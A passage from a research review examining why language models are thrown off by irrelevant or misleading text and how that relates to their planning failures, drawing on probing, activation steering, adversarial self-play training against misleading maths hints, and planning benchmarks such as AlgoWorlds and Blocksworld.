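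The paper's evidence from inside the model is mostly correlational. Gupta and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise badly presented prompts from 30 measurements of a model's activity. It recognised side tasks and shuffled sentences almost perfectly on new problems. But when they left one kind of load out of its training, its score on that kind averaged only 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different kinds of load therefore don't seem to share a single pattern of activity.

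They also pushed the models' activity towards the state associated with well-presented prompts. This raised scores on questions about research papers and legal contracts by an average of 0.42 points out of 100. Irrelevant documents had lowered scores on such questions by 22 to 27 points, averaged over four models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The classifier can detect a messy prompt, but the tiny gain from steering gives little reason to think that what it detects causes the errors.

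### Training a model against its own distractions

If the transformer design fixed how much harm distractors do, training the same network could not reduce it. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, provide a test of this. Their method has a single model play two roles. As the adversary, it writes a plausible but misleading hint for a maths problem. As the reasoner, it tries to solve the problem with and without the hint. The adversary's reward is

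reward = success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

If the reasoner solves a problem in seven of eight tries without the hint and in three of eight with it, the hint gets a reward of 0.5. A hint gets no reward if the reasoner can't solve the problem even without it. The reasoner is rewarded for correct answers, so it has to learn to resist hints that keep changing as it improves.

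Zhang and colleagues then added irrelevant text to three sets of questions and compared the original Qwen3-4B with the trained version. The added text lowered the original model's score by an average of 10.5 points and the trained model's by 8.1. The drop shrank from 9.4 points to 4.9 on MMLU, a set of questions from many academic subjects, and from 19.0 to 16.2 on elementary science questions. It did not shrink on school arithmetic, where it was only 3 points to begin with. All the training problems were in maths, so the gains in other subjects suggest that the model learned something fairly general about misleading text.

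Zhang and colleagues included an important control, ordinary training on the same budget, when they measured maths ability but not when they measured resistance to distractors. Three models trained with helpful hints lost 10.5 to 11.2 points, so more maths training doesn't automatically make a model harder to distract. But those models' training also differed in other ways.

The adversary still found effective hints in a run about three times as long as the main ones, but it was improving too, so this doesn't show that the architecture sets a limit. A separate run gives better evidence because its misleading hints were fixed, all written in advance by Gemini 3 Flash. These hints lowered the model's score by more than 5 points on 3.9% of steps in the first half of training, but on only 1.0% in the second. The model seems to have learned to handle fixed distractions without a change in architecture.

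Most likely, the architecture lets irrelevant text affect the answer, and training largely determines how much. That would also explain why the same distractors lower the scores of similarly designed models by such different amounts. There is less evidence for large models. Hints from the trained 4-billion-parameter model lowered Gemini 3 Flash's average on seven maths benchmarks from 78.4% to 73.2% and GPT-5.1's from 39.6% to 35.7%. GPT-5.1's score without hints is so low that the model probably ran with little or no long reasoning. Nobody in the study trained either model to resist such hints.

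### Whether the cause is too much maths and code

Liu and colleagues call models' reasoning "heavily domain-dependent", which suggests that more varied training would help. *General-Reasoner* (2025) describes models trained to reason across many subjects. On the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, its 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.5%, compared with 12.2% for the standard instruction-following version of the same base model. This comparison is a weak test of whether varied training helps, because both scores are close to the bottom of the scale and neither model had trained only on maths and code.

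Other results count against the explanation more clearly. Irrelevant clauses cause errors even in school arithmetic, which models have practised a lot. Some skill also carries over from maths to other subjects. Seirênes trained only on maths but became harder to distract elsewhere. Long reasoning, which developers train largely on problems with checkable answers, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score more on General365's strategy problems than in any other category.

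### Cases with more than one plausible explanation

Distance affected the models' answers about coffee in much the same way as their answers about the car wash. This points to a learned link between short trips and walking, more than to the distance drawing attention away from the car. The link seems to determine the answer mainly when the text doesn't state what the trip has to achieve, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered correctly once the goal was written down.

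The errors on long Stroop lists probably need two explanations. The habit of reading words explains the wrong answers, and the influence of earlier mistakes on later answers could explain why errors increase.

The greedy explanation fits AlgoWorlds least well, because a model that generally took the cheapest option at each step should have done badly on the vehicle assignments as well as the journeys. The number of combinations to compare seems to explain the poor journeys better, perhaps together with mistakes in adding up so many totals. The greedy explanation fits better when a model writes about later moves but ignores them when choosing, as the models playing four-in-a-row mostly did.

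Faulty tests can exaggerate any of these weaknesses. General365 probably does, because it has a wrong answer key and filters out easy problems. But faulty tests cannot explain all the failures. For example, models also fail on AlgoWorlds, where an exact algorithm supplies the answer key.

### Whether planning failure and distraction have one cause

A planner has to find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. In a task with hundreds of blocks, whether a move is legal may depend on only two or three of them. If a model fails to find the relevant facts, it will plan badly for the same reason that it answers badly when a document distracts it.

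Long plans also produce their own distractors. Each time a block moves, its old position becomes out of date but stays in the model's working. After 200 moves, the text resembles Wang and Sun's streams of changing values, in which models often reported an old value as the current one. A model that used outdated positions would be expected to produce illegal actions, the most common fault in older models' failed plans. Researchers could test this by checking whether the illegal actions would have been legal earlier in the plan. If many would have been, that would be good evidence that the two kinds of error share a cause.

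*DUPLEX* (2026) also supports this view. It discusses systems in which a language model only translates a task into formal notation and a conventional solver searches for the plan. Small omissions in the translation frequently make the solver fail. Because the model does no planning in these systems, such failures come from how it interpreted the task.

The results on obfuscation and distraction suggest more than one cause. Corrêa and colleagues found that models plan worse without meaningful names, but meaningful text is usually more harmful when a model has to ignore it. A sentence about computers lowered the score for "Berlin" far more than a single random word did, and documents resembling the question did more damage than unrelated ones of the same length. The contrast isn't perfect, because names chosen to mislead also ruin plans.

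Tools also affect the two weaknesses differently. A solver made up for GPT-5.4's trouble with renamed Blocksworld tasks, while search tools and calculators made distraction worse in NoisyBench. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the solver took over the part of the task that the model was bad at, while a search engine gives a distracted model more text to sort through. Code that measures the colours in a Stroop picture is a fairer comparison with the solver, and it helps a great deal.

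Longer reasoning accounts for most of the progress in planning, but its effect on distraction varies. It made Claude Opus 4 easier to distract in the experiments by Gema and colleagues. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points without long reasoning and by 14.7 points with it, though the sample was small. But reasoning usually helped models follow statements that contradicted what they knew. The difference may depend on whether the model can identify the right statement before it starts to reason from it.

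The strongest argument that planning failures and distraction have separate causes is that models make poor choices even when they have the facts, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in AlgoWorlds. Some of those runs may have involved overlooked facts, but the task also requires comparing many combinations, and a model can ignore the distractors and still do that badly. Planning failures and distraction therefore probably overlap in one step, finding the facts that currently apply, and otherwise have different causes.

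Seirênes trained Qwen3-4B against misleading hints, which raised its average on ordinary maths problems from 47.8% to 58.0%. Two standard training methods with the same budget reached 52.1% and 53.7%. Learning to resist distraction therefore seems to help even when problems contain no deliberate distractors. Giving the trained model planning tasks would test this explanation further. If it made fewer illegal moves but its valid plans were no more likely to be the shortest, that would support a shared difficulty in keeping track of facts and a separate one in choosing between plans.
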